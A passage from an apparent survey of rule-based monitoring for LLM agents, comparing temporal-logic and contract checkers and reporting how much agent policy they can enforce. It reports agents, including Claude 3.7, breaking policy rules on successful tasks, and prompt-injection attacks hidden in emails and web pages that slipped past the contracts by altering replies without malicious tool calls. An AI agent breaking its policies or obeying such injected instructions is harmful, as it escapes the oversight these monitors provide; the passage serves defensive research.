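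The joint score also depends heavily on which rules it includes. Xiao and colleagues replayed customer-service runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and counted a task only if the agent completed it in all four attempts. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but broke a rule at least once on each of those tasks. Almost all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the joint scores were 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

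### How much of a policy fits

Nobody seems to have measured what share of real agent policies temporal logic can express. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, Hong and others found in 2026 that symbolic checks can enforce a substantial fraction of clearly specified policy requirements, and that temporal properties are a key class among them. The finding doesn't cover requirements that are unclear or unstated.

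Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of 28 existing security policies for agents before the run. The other six depended on facts that exist only during the run. The policies were short Python functions that examined one call at a time, so the figure measures only how much a checker can determine from the plan alone.

Xiao and colleagues checked 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, and their contracts detected about 75%. Giving the monitor the correct value of its most influential proposition raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages, 82% of the attacks that got past the contracts involved no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's written reply, which a formula about tool calls cannot forbid.

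Other recent languages extend what a rule can refer to. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) takes its rules from first-order LTL and uses them to measure, enforce and train compliance with procedures. *Sapien* (2026) uses regular expressions, which chip designers had also preferred to temporal operators, with variables that carry values from one call to later ones. Its policies may also contain conditions in plain English, which a language model evaluates during the run.
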